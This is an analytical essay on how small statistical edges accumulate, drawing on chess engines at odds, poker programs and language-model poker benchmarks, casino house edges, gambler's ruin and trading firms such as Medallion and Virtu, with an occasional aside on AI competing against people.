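Leela could not win a game at rook odds against a perfect opponent. It has to choose among losing moves, and an engine that assumed perfect replies would have little basis for choosing between them. Kaufman wrote in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) that when two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one has the higher expected result, which can depend on the opponent. In the case he discussed, giving up a rook would have lost slowly but surely. The alternative was the better practical try because it allowed the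 opponent a brilliant checkmate that even a grandmaster might miss.

The positions that cause trouble vary with the handicap. In Jerusalem, Leela kept positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something or ran short of time. In the queen-for-knight games, it often played for closed positions instead, where locked pawns gave the human's queen little to attack. Players struggled to break through without giving material back. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which left more chances for a mistake.

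General playing strength was not enough to play well with a handicap. The developers first used Leela's ordinary networks with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume a weaker opponent, but the quality of play fell quickly as they removed more pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that when bishops were missing, the network seemed to play as if they were still there and neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses. The developers had to train networks for particular handicaps. They also gave Leela a book of openings that Kaufman chose partly by how well each had worked against people, according to Naphth's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). By December 2025 the handicap versions had played more than a million games. An AI trying to exploit human errors in other activities would need similar practice, but few activities allow a million attempts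 without consequences for failure.

### Time to think

Extra thinking time helps the human a great deal. The table shows how Leela fared at two handicaps and several speeds.

| Leela's handicap | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 (average 2714) | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | Jerusalem players (average 2166) | 18, 8, 5 |
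| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Hikaru Nakamura | 13, 2, 1 |
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds per move | Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 |

At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games. The difference of about 600 points corresponds to roughly 0.04 pawns per move by Regan's formula. Leela played quickly in Jerusalem, so the comparison mainly reflects how much better people play when they have time.

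The knight-odds results are harder to compare because they come from different opponents and different versions of Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports the Lenderman match, which was unofficial. Leela's result was still a big advance on that of the older engine Komodo, which had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 against grandmasters at the same handicap. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman recounts that Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, won his first game against Leela and later lost ten in a row. Kaufman thought that 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move would make the same match about even. Another participant in the discussion doubted that a few extra minutes could be worth the 338 points that this estimate implies.

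Slow games at knight odds give some support to Kaufman. In a classical match, Joel Benjamin won two games and Leela won one, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. After Jerusalem, the organisers estimated that at classical speed a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. The strongest humans are well above both levels. Uri Blass, who helped organise the Jerusalem event, also expects people to improve with practice. In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, he predicts that top players who scored 50% at some handicap would do better in a rematch. Xiong, who won a prize despite a losing record on his first day, is a small example.

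### When both sides have engines

In correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines, almost every game is now drawn.

Decisive games used to be common in correspondence chess. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In the 27th championship, which ended in 2014, only 16 of 136 games had a winner, according to *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament*. Aleksandr Dronov won it with three wins and 13 draws.

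The 33rd final ended in August 2025, with ten players sharing the title. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counted 126 draws and ten wins, all awarded because Dronov had died during the event. In the 34th final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, and all were draws, according to Tani's 2026 *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, estimates that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are now draws.

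People may have improved on their engines' play until quite recently. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship in 2022, credited his success partly to human ideas. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) explained that engines were still weak at long-term planning in positions with a fixed structure. If people still have that advantage, they no longer win games with it in the world final.

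The same trend appears more weakly among humans playing without help. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), three-quarters of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. The article attributes the change to players making far fewer mistakes. A player's advantage can grow only through the opponent's errors, so if chess is a draw with correct play, as most experts believe, a player who makes only small errors can draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

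Engines still beat one another in the Top Chess Engine Championship, but the organisers choose the openings there. Even so, 47% of the games in the 2025 final were draws, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). Correspondence players choose their own openings and can avoid risky ones.

Nearly all of the advantage in this game therefore disappears when both players have the same tools, though business rivals who use the same AI can still differ in what else they own. The Jerusalem players lost to Leela from winning positions partly because they had to find their moves on their own. With an engine's help and an extra rook, any of them should have won easily.

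Correspondence players are now trying to make small advantages count again. A tournament that began in November 2025 is testing a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, as a tie-break. A win scores 5–0, an ordinary draw 2–2, and a draw in which one player finishes with more material 3–1 in that player's favor. An extra pawn that isn't enough to win the game can therefore still decide the tournament.

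## Poker: a small win rate over thousands of hands

Poker involves more luck than chess, and players can't see what their opponents hold, so a player can make the best possible decision at every turn and still lose all evening. In Texas hold'em, the most popular version, each player receives two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt onto the table in stages. Players bet in four rounds. At each turn a player can fold (give up), call (match the current bet) or raise, and in the no-limit game a raise can be as large as the player's whole stack of chips. A hand is one deal, from the shuffle to the payout.

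Before play begins, two players must put in fixed bets, the small blind and the big blind. Results are usually measured in big blinds, and winning margins are so small that researchers count in thousandths of a big blind per hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, or 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With a big blind of $10, that is 50 cents a hand.

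### Two matches against professionals

In January 2017, a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in that game. The professionals shared $200,000, mostly according to their results. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, report that Libratus won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each of the four individually. A program with no edge would win by that much in about two of every 10,000 such matches. This implies a standard error (the typical amount by which luck shifts an average) of about 40 thousandths.

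Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's next program, played the more common six-player game. It faced 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million at poker, with five playing on any given day. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days and earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on their results. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 25 thousandths.

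That is much weaker evidence than the Libratus result. A program with no edge would do this well about 2.8% of the time. If the test had also allowed for the possibility that Pluribus was the weaker player, the figure would have been 5.6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The players also happened to play 13 hands beyond the planned 10,000. Including them would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand and added about 7% to Pluribus's total winnings over the 12 days.

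In a second experiment, two professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Across both players, they lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. If Pluribus had no edge, both experiments would produce results this good for it only about once in 2,500 times.

### How Pluribus plays

Pluribus began with random moves and learned by playing against copies of itself, without any records of human games. After each practice hand, the learning algorithm reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It kept a running total of these differences, called regrets, and chose actions with higher regret more often in later hands. Eight days of this on a single server produced a rough strategy for the whole game. At 2019 prices, the computing would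 have cost about $144.

During play, Pluribus follows this rough strategy in the first betting round, then usually searches a limited distance ahead for a better one. Beyond that point, it assumes that each player will finish the hand in one of four ways: by following the rough strategy, or by leaning towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every pair of cards it could be holding before acting on the pair it has, because opponents would soon learn to fold against a player who bet heavily only with the best cards.

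Pluribus looks ahead no further than the end of the current hand, which takes about 20 seconds when it plays against itself. It doesn't forecast the session or adapt to its opponents, and it has no information about who they are. Every hand in the experiment started with the same number of chips. Its success is good evidence that an agent can win over thousands of decisions without seeing far ahead, which is one part of the argument from small edges.

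### Why equilibrium play cannot lose between two players

Both programs grew out of the search for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average.

Suppose Anna plays her half of an equilibrium against Ben. Ben's half is a best reply to hers, so any other strategy earns him the same or less, and whatever he gives up goes to her. She therefore does at least as well as she would if both played the equilibrium. If they alternate seats, the game is symmetric and that equilibrium result is zero on average.

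Anna's strategy doesn't guarantee a profit. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time, and doing so breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Poker is so complicated that people make choices that lose money against an equilibrium strategy, and the program's edge comes entirely from those losses. As in chess, it would have no edge against an opponent who made no mistakes.

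The proof fails once Clara joins the table. Ben's mistakes may now benefit Clara instead of Anna, and may even cost Anna money. Ben and Clara could also team up against her, as players do in the board game Diplomacy. There may also be many equilibria, which creates another difficulty. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with lemonade sellers who each want to stand as far as possible from the others on a ring. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each seller picks a different arrangement and takes a place in it, they may end up bunched together.

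Pluribus therefore had no guarantee against five opponents, so the evidence for its strength is its results. These were fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals didn't find a weakness to exploit. They might have found one with more time. Programs beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but people learned to beat those programs with more experience against them. Brown and Sandholm suggest that this may be because the programs' training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium.

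### Taking luck out of the score

Brown and Sandholm corrected the Pluribus results with a method called AIVAT. Suppose a player is waiting for the last shared card. There is a 20% chance of a good card, which would make the player's position worth about 30 big blinds, and an 80% chance of a bad one, which would make it worth −5. The average is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5, or 2 big blinds. If the good card comes and the player wins 34 big blinds, AIVAT records

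34 − 30 + 2 = 6.

The correction subtracts the estimated value of what happened and adds the average estimated value of what could have happened. It averages zero over all the possible cards, so bad estimates leave more of the luck in the result but don't favour either side.

AIVAT treats Pluribus's own choices in the same way, because Pluribus picks among actions with known probabilities. It also accounts for how Pluribus would have done with the other cards it might have held. It can't treat human decisions this way, because nobody knows how often a given professional would have bluffed in the same position. In practice, AIVAT reduces the variance by a factor of about nine.

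A simpler method is to deal the same cards twice. *Game Arena* (2026), a tournament design for ten language models, has two models play each series of 100 hands and then play it again with their seats and cards swapped, so neither can finish ahead just by getting better cards.

These methods help researchers measure an edge sooner, but they don't change what a player actually wins. A professional who loses a large pot to an unlucky card still loses the money, even if AIVAT corrects for that luck when estimating the player's win rate.

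### How many hands Pluribus needs

Averaging over 10,000 hands divides the standard deviation by 100, so the published standard error of 25 thousandths of a big blind implies a standard deviation of 2.5 big blinds per hand after the correction. Without the correction, which cut the variance ninefold, the standard deviation would be three times as large, or about 7.5 big blinds. That is about 157 times Pluribus's edge per hand. The same ratio is 50 for the 51% coin and 18 for a good batter.

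The total edge catches up with one standard deviation of luck after 157², or about 25,000 hands, and with two after about 99,000.

| Hands | Chance that Pluribus is ahead in chips | Chance that it is ahead after AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 98% | nearly 100% |

The professionals played about 180 hands an hour when they used four tables at once. At that pace, 99,000 hands would take 550 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work. The figures in the table also depend on the measured edge being exactly right. If the true edge were one standard error lower, Pluribus would need about 440,000 hands to have the same 98% chance of being ahead.

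Some published comparisons use far too few hands. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) tests each language model on 100 hands against Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018. The small model Qwen3-4B finishes ahead of GPT-5, but with noise of 7.5 big blinds per hand, luck would typically shift a 100-hand average by 750 thousandths of a big blind, about 16 times Pluribus's edge. Even a very long match can be indecisive. After 900,000 hands against Slumbot, the program in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) was ahead by 13.5 thousandths per hand, with a margin of error of 36.7.

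### Ordinary players and the 1,471 hands

Skill shows in fewer hands when the players are less evenly matched. *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) used a year of records from a major poker site, covering more than 600,000 accounts. It ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months by how far their winnings exceeded what luck would explain, then compared the best 1% with the worst 1% using random hands from the second six months. The top group came out ahead three quarters of the time once each side had 1,471 hands.

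Many laws depend on whether skill or chance predominates in a game. If skill decides half of all contests and a coin toss decides the rest, the better player wins 75% of them, which is why the threshold is three quarters. By the same standard, Pluribus would need about 11,000 hands to have a 75% chance of finishing ahead of the professionals it played.

Most of the difference comes from the size of the edge. The best and worst 1% were 212 thousandths of a big blind per hand apart, more than four times Pluribus's margin. When the study compared the best and worst 10% instead, the number of hands rose to 6,512. The players in each comparison mostly sat at different tables, so these figures don't describe matches between them. As a check on the noise, they imply a standard deviation of about 8.5 big blinds per hand, close to the estimate for Pluribus.

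The records also show how easily players could overestimate their edge. The 10% of players with the highest win rates in the first six months won 327 thousandths per hand, averaged over all their hands. In the next six months, those who were still playing won 51 thousandths per hand.

### Programs since Pluribus

The strongest program in the published comparisons is GTO Wizard AI, which approximates an equilibrium and calculates its strategy during play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues, who work for its developer, have since used it to test language models at two-player poker. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports further tests against GTO Wizard AI.

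| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | −646 |
| Slumbot | −194 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 |
| GPT-5.5 | −132 |
| Expert-written rules without a language model | −132 |
| GPT-5.5 with the expert-written rules | −57 |

GPT-4 would have lost less than half as much by folding. Even GPT-5.3 misread the suits of its cards in about 2% of hands. In the last test in the table, ordinary software identified the situation, looked up advice from experienced players and gave GPT-5.5 a short list of reasonable actions. The software's rules and GPT-5.5 each lost 132 thousandths on their own, but only 57 together.

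GPT-5.4 finished its 5,000 hands about 1,450 big blinds ahead of GTO Wizard AI in actual chips, but after correcting for luck with AIVAT, its estimated result was a loss of 0.178 big blinds per hand. Claude Opus 4.6 also finished ahead in chips despite playing worse than its opponent.

More recent models have improved, but perhaps not by much. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first among 28 language models at two-player poker. Its rating was 27 points above GPT-5.5's, and their margins of error overlapped. This ranking compares language models with one another, so it doesn't measure how far the leader is from equilibrium play.

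### Fees and the size of the game

Outside research matches, players have to pay a fee known as the rake. The site that Potter van Loon and colleagues studied took 5% of each pot, up to a cap, unless the hand ended in the first betting round. This reduced the share of players who were ahead from 37.5% to 32%.

Players win only what other players lose, so the average loss per hand across all players equals the average fee. This loss can be compared with Pluribus's edge of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

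| Big blind | Average fee per hand, in thousandths of a big blind | Left of Pluribus's edge |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 94 | −46 |
| $2 | 51 | −3 |
| $10 | 18 | 30 |

Against opponents as good as those professionals, Pluribus would have lost money at the two lower stakes, because even a modest fee can exceed a superhuman player's edge. Its edge would have been larger against the weaker opponents who actually play at those stakes.

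The highest stakes have the lowest fee but far fewer players, about 34,000 accounts compared with 457,000 at the lowest stakes. Pluribus would earn 30 thousandths of a $10 blind, or 30 cents, per hand. At 180 hands an hour, that is $54 an hour. The records contain roughly 6 million hands at these stakes in a year. A copy of Pluribus at every table would have made less than $2 million from them, or about $14 million if its edge before fees had been five times as large. Winnings compound only if the player can move to higher stakes, where there are fewer opponents and, according to earlier research that the study cites, smaller differences in skill.

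### Opponents who leave, learn or ban

Winning players depend on a supply of losing ones. In the second half of the year, players with fewer than 100 hands lost an average of 799 thousandths per hand before fees, while everyone else lost an average of 46 thousandths. Some of the players with fewer than 100 hands probably stopped because they ran out of money, so they could have quit because of bad luck as well as bad play. Nearly all groups of regular players made a profit before fees, which must have come largely from occasional players and newcomers.

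A surprising number of regular losers kept playing. Of the worst 10% in the first six months, 57% played again in the next six, compared with 64% of the best 10%. The missing players may have quit, changed stakes or dropped out of the records for some other reason. So the evidence that losing players leave is fairly good for beginners but weak for people who have already played 1,000 hands.

Players who stay can learn from the programs that beat them. At the end of each day of the Libratus match, the professionals received a log of the program's cards, which they could study for weaknesses in its play. Overnight, Libratus computed better replies to the bet sizes they used most. It often bet far more than the pot contained, which surprised them. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Brown recalls that poker players were shocked and says that professionals now all train with bots.

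GTO Wizard sells its software as a study tool. *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, 2026) describes a version for pot-limit Omaha that lets customers enter an opponent's typical mistakes and practise exploiting them. Studying with the program is less effective than using it during play, since a person can't memorise a strategy for every situation. But studying reduces the mistakes that an equilibrium player profits from, and any player can buy the software.

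Poker rooms also try to keep programs out. *AI Poker Bots*, an article by Patrickson on a poker affiliate site, describes how the rooms detect and ban programs, though they can ban only the ones they catch. Because people play poker for money, Brown and Sandholm judged the risk of releasing Pluribus's code greater than the benefit, so they published an outline of its main algorithms instead.

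## Casinos: the house edge and its limits

In roulette, the payouts fix the casino's edge before anyone bets, and the croupier makes no decisions that affect the odds. Casinos therefore show what a small, known edge earns over a very large number of bets, without the uncertainty about skill that complicates poker.

### Where the 5.26% comes from

The house edge is the average share of each bet that the casino keeps. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets: 18 red, 18 black and two green. A dollar on red wins a dollar if the ball lands in a red pocket and loses otherwise, so the player's average result in dollars is

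(18 − 20) / 38 = −2/38, a loss of 5.26 cents.

The two green pockets on an American roulette wheel produce the whole house edge, since an even-money bet such as red would break even without them. A bet on a single number pays 35 to 1 and loses in the other 37 pockets, so its average result is (35 − 37)/38, or −2/38 of the stake, the same as for the even-money bet.

The noise, though, is about $1 per dollar bet on red, or 19 times the edge, which is almost the same ratio as for a good batter. On a single number it is $5.76, or about 110 times the edge. To have a 98% chance of being ahead, the casino needs about 1,400 equal bets on red but 48,000 on single numbers.

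### How steady the income is

In 2025, customers bet $150.3 billion in Nevada's slot machines and the casinos kept $10.7 billion, or 7.13%, according to *Nevada Gaming Win 2025*, from the University Libraries at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV). *Nevada Slot Machines* (2025), from UNLV's Center for Gaming Research, shows that the casinos' monthly share stayed between 4.72% and 8.10% from January 2004 to May 2025, except in March 2020, when the casinos closed partway through the month.

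Luck probably explains very little of even that variation. Suppose the average bet were $1 and its result had a standard deviation of $10. Over the 12.5 billion such bets in a month, luck would typically shift the casinos' win by about $1 million, out of nearly $900 million. Some of the variation seems to come from bookkeeping, because an unusually high January often follows an unusually low December. The casinos also raised their edge over the period, from 5.72% in 2004 to 7.20% in early 2025.

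Table games vary more. UNLV Center for Gaming Research's *Nevada Table Games* (2026) shows that casinos kept between 9% and 26% of the money customers spent on roulette chips in every month they were open from January 2004 to February 2026. These percentages are higher than the 5.26% house edge, which is a share of each bet, because customers bet the same chips several times. Someone who buys $100 of chips and makes $361 in bets loses $19 on average.

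Baccarat is the least steady of the main games. The share casinos keep has ranged from 2.9% to 26.5% a month. The edge on its main bets is only a little over 1%, and much of the money comes from a few people betting very large sums. Thompson (2026), in *Baccarat carries Nevada's October win*, reports that casinos on the Las Vegas Strip won $221.1 million at baccarat in October, keeping 21.2%. If they had kept 16.2%, as Nevada casinos did in 2025, they would have won about $52 million less from the same play, which is nearly all of the Strip's growth over the previous October.

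Bookmakers can lose money for a whole month. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Monthly Revenue Report* (2026) shows that they lost $10.9 million on basketball in July, although they won $155 million on it over the full year. Few basketball games take place in July, so much of the loss probably came from payouts on earlier bets, such as those on the season's champion. Those bets are strongly correlated because everyone who backed the same team wins together.

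### Doubling $100 on red

Suppose a player has $100 and bets on red until they either reach $200 or lose everything. Their chance of success depends heavily on the size of their bets.

Let p be the chance of winning a bet and q the chance of losing it, and let r be q/p. For a player who bets one dollar at a time and has x dollars, the average value of r to the power of their fortune is the same after a bet as before it:

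p·r^(x+1) + q·r^(x−1) = r^x.

When play ends, the player has either the target of N dollars, with probability P, or nothing. The average must still equal r^x, so P·r^N + (1 − P) = r^x, which gives

P = (1 − r^x) / (1 − r^N).

This is the formula for gambler's ruin. On red, r is 20/18, or 10/9. With x = 100 and N = 200, P comes to 1/(1 + (10/9)^100), or about one in 37,650. A single bet of $100 succeeds 47.4% of the time. The table fills in some sizes between these, using the formula for the average length of play that Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, give alongside their own results. (Ekhad is Zeilberger's computer.)

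| Size of each bet | Chance of doubling $100 | Average number of bets | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 47.4% | 1 | $100 |
| $50 | 44.8% | 4 | $199 |
| $10 | 25.9% | 92 | $918 |
| $1 | 0.003% | 1,900 | $1,900 |

The result follows from the last column. The player loses an average of 5.26 cents per dollar staked, whatever the size of the bet. The cautious player stakes the original $100 about 19 times over, so the average loss is about $100.

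### Why the weaker side should bet big

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that a player with less than an even chance on each bet does best with what they called bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Someone with $150 who wants $200 would therefore bet $50. If the chance of winning is above one half, the smallest possible bets are best. A player who bets $1 at a time on the 51% coin doubles $100 about 98% of the time, compared with 51% for a single $100 bet.

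Many small decisions therefore favour whoever has the edge, and the weaker side does best with a few large ones. If people believed that an AI was slightly better than them at some contest, they would have reason to settle it in one early confrontation instead of competing daily for years. This assumes that the AI's edge is no larger in the big confrontation than in the small ones. Even then, bold play only reduces the weaker side's disadvantage. The roulette player still fails more often than not, and would do better to keep the $100.

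A casino can take the bold option away by limiting the size of bets. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, cites a theorem by Wilkins that the player should still bet as much as the rules allow if the limit is the target divided by a whole number of three or more. With a $10 limit, no way of betting on red gives a player more than a 25.9% chance of turning $100 into $200. Schweinsberg proves that for some other limits, betting slightly less than the maximum is occasionally better.

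### Ruin and the size of bets

Bet limits also protect the casino from ruin. Suppose customers keep betting a fixed amount on red forever. The chance that the casino eventually runs out of money is 0.9^k, where k is the number of such bets its reserves would cover. With $1 million in reserve and $100,000 bets, the chance is 35%. With $10,000 bets, it is about one in 37,600. The edge is 5.26% in both cases, so the added safety comes entirely from having larger reserves relative to the bets.

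Interest payments, as well as luck at the tables, can threaten a casino's finances. Vegas Inc's *Nevada gaming abstract shows Las Vegas Strip revenue remains strong* (2026) reports that profits of Strip casinos fell by 81.2% in the 2025 fiscal year, as interest payments used up much of their revenue.

Someone with an edge can also lose money by betting too much of it at once. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the share of wealth to stake for the fastest long-run growth. For an even-money bet it is 2p − 1, or 2% for the 51% coin. A bettor who starts with 100 units and follows the rule has a median of 122 after 1,000 tosses. One who stakes 10% each time has a median of 5, even though every toss is in their favour. At that stake, the edge adds 0.2% per toss, but alternating between gains and losses reduces growth by about 0.5%, compared with a tiny amount at a stake of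 1%.

Betting too little also has a drawback, because it takes more time. Ekhad and Zeilberger consider a player who wins 60% of even-money bets and wants to double $100. Betting $1 at a time is almost certain to succeed but takes 500 rounds on average. Betting about a tenth of current wealth each round takes 45 rounds and still succeeds 99.99% of the time.

### Card counting

Roulette spins are independent, so past spins don't help a player predict the next one. In blackjack, players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over, and cards already played stay out of the deck until the next shuffle, so the odds change as cards are dealt. The odds move towards the player when many aces and ten-valued cards remain, partly because an ace with a ten-valued card traditionally pays the player one and a half times the stake, while a dealer with the same hand takes only the stake.

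The mathematician Edward Thorp first played blackjack on a trip to Las Vegas in 1958, using a strategy from an article by Roger Baldwin and three colleagues. He came home determined to find a way to win, according to UCI Libraries' online exhibit *A Winning Hand*. Thorp (1961) showed in *A Favorable Strategy for Twenty-One* that a player could have the edge, and his book *Beat the Dealer* then taught the method to the public. The player bets heavily when the odds are good and lightly when they are bad, as Time's *Games* explained.

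As an invented example, suppose a player has a 1% disadvantage on two hands out of three and a 1% advantage on the third. Always betting $10 loses about 3 cents a hand on average. Betting $10 on the bad hands and $50 on the good ones gains 10 cents. The standard deviation is then about $30 a hand, or 300 times the edge, nearly twice the ratio for the poker program Pluribus. The expected gain would take about 90,000 hands to equal one standard deviation of the total, and a card counter needs enough money to keep playing until then.

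Casinos responded by using more decks, so that each card played changes the mix of remaining cards less. Removing one ten-valued card lowers the proportion of such cards by 1.4 percentage points in a single deck, but by only 0.2 in six decks. Casinos also began shuffling earlier. The remaining cards tend to differ most from a normal deck near the end, so an early shuffle removes the counter's best opportunities.

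Thorp also found a way to beat two baccarat side bets, on hands called natural eight and natural nine. In a passage that UCI Libraries quote, he recalls that the Dunes and the Sands stopped offering those bets after he and his companions showed that the system worked at the tables.

Some casinos also regard counting as cheating and ban people who do it, according to Wikisage's *Card counting*. Creative Computing (1977), a computer magazine, repeated the folklore that Thorp had been told not to return to Las Vegas because he had won too much. But in 1982 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a casino could not exclude the card counter Ken Uston on its own authority, because only the state's gaming regulator could make a rule excluding counters.

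A casino with a small edge can keep it for decades because it decides which games to offer and, in many places, whom to let in. Comparisons between an AI and a casino usually leave out this control. An AI that enters someone else's market with a small edge is closer to the position of Edward Thorp, the card counter. His arithmetic was right, but the casinos could remove his edge by shuffling whenever they liked.

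### Limits on the house

Casinos also can't set their edge as high as they like. Nevada lets a slot machine keep at most 25% of the money people put into it, according to Velotta's *Nevada slot machines are getting tighter, says UNLV report*. In practice the machines keep far less, so something other than the legal maximum must hold the edge down, probably customers' ability to go elsewhere or stop playing. From 2004 to 2025, machines on the tourist-heavy Strip kept an average of 7.56%, compared with 5.62% on the Boulder Strip, where more of the customers are locals who return often enough to compare casinos.

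The gains also compound very little. Unlike the bettor with the 51% coin, a casino can't raise its stakes as it gets richer, because its customers decide how much to bet. Its owners can build another casino, but they then have to find customers for it. In 2025, Nevada's casinos had an edge on about $185.5 billion of bets, and their total win grew by 1.23%.

The state can also stop the games. Nevada closed its casinos in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and the monthly records show zeros for every table game and slot machine in April and May.

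## Trading firms: profits from short-lived signals

Trading firms fit the argument from small edges better than casinos do. A casino earns its edge on bets its customers choose, whereas a trading firm decides what to buy and sell, can trade millions of times a day, and can put its profits into larger trades. Some firms try to predict prices over the next few seconds, days or weeks. Others, known as market makers, mostly avoid prediction and earn a small margin by standing ready to buy or sell at any moment.

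### Predicting prices: the Medallion fund

The Medallion fund, which the mathematician James Simons and his colleague James Ax launched in 1988, has the best-known record in price prediction. After fees, the fund gained 9% in its first year and lost 4% in its second, while American shares rose by 16% and then 30%, according to Of Dollars And Data. Simons then had the game theorist Elwyn Berlekamp redesign the trading system, and in 1990 the fund returned 55%. Berlekamp reasoned that small edges add up over many trades. According to *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman*, a set of notes on a book about the fund, he told a colleague that someone who trades a lot needs to be right only 51% of the time.

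Medallion gained an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years before fees, according to a study by the finance professor Bradford Cornell cited in Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. CXO Advisory also reports Cornell's figures that the average after fees was 39.2% and that $100 left in the fund for all 31 years would have grown to $398.7 million before fees.

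Cornell took the returns from the book, so his study doesn't confirm them independently. Financial Advisor's *Is Trump Backer Robert Mercer a Billionaire* is a better check. It uses a 2012 filing with the US Labor Department for the 2000s and investors' figures for other years, and also arrives at about 40% a year after fees.

Robert Mercer, who co-led Renaissance Technologies (the company behind Medallion) until 2017, supposedly said that the firm was right 50.75% of the time. The evidence for this remark is weak. In *Win rate*, Sabella (2025) quotes it from memory of a book and asks other traders what it means, and they give different answers. Renaissance doesn't publish its trades, so outsiders can't check the number.

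The remark about being right 50.75% of the time fits Medallion's returns, at least if that figure already allows for trading costs. On even-money bets, that success rate gives an average profit of 1.5% of the stake, with a standard deviation about 67 times as large. Medallion's average annual return before fees was 2.1 times its standard deviation. To reach that ratio, the fund would need about 19,000 independent bets a year, or 77 per trading day, which a fund that trades thousands of securities could manage.

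### Making markets: Virtu

A market maker posts two prices, one at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell. If it buys a share at $20.00 and sells it a moment later at $20.01, it earns a cent. Its customers accept the gap because they want to trade immediately. The market maker risks selling to customers who know more than it does and buy just before the price goes up.

Virtu Financial, an American market maker, described this business in unusual detail when it prepared to go public in 2014. Its first filing drew press attention for reporting that Virtu had lost money on only one day out of 1,238, a figure that Themis Trading's *12 Facts From The Virtu S-1 That You May Have Missed* (2014) repeats. Virtu's amended *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014) extends the record by two months, to one losing day in 1,278.

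This record allows an estimate of how small the edge on each trade could be. If daily results follow a bell curve and one day in 1,238 loses money, the average day must be about 3.15 standard deviations above zero. The amended filing groups all 1,278 days by income, which allows a second estimate. The average works out at about $1.5 million and the standard deviation at about $0.5 million, a ratio of 3.1.

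Noise grows with the square root of the number of independent trades, so the edge on one trade, in standard deviations of that trade, is 3.15 divided by the square root of the number of independent trades that day. Virtu made about 3.2 million trades a day in early 2014, but nobody outside the firm knows how many of them were independent.

| Independent trades per day | Noise per trade, as a multiple of the edge | Equivalent win rate on even-money bets |
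|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 32 | 51.6% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 50.5% |
| 3.2 million | 568 | 50.09% |

The true figure is probably well above the bottom row, because Virtu hedges. When it buys something, it tries to sell the same thing, or something that moves with it, elsewhere. One decision can therefore produce several trades, and if the price moves, one side gains while the other loses. Hedging would also help explain why 49.6% of Virtu's trades lost money. The edge was about 50 cents a trade.

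Virtu stated in the filing that it doesn't do predictive trading. Its software freezes any strategy whose revenue falls outside preset limits, even when this costs the firm some profit in a volatile market. This is feedback control with a time horizon close to zero. Virtu and Medallion both support the claim that an agent can profit for years without predicting distant events.

### Grinold's law

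In 1989 Richard Grinold, a researcher on investment methods, published a formula that he called the fundamental law of active management:

IR = IC × √N.

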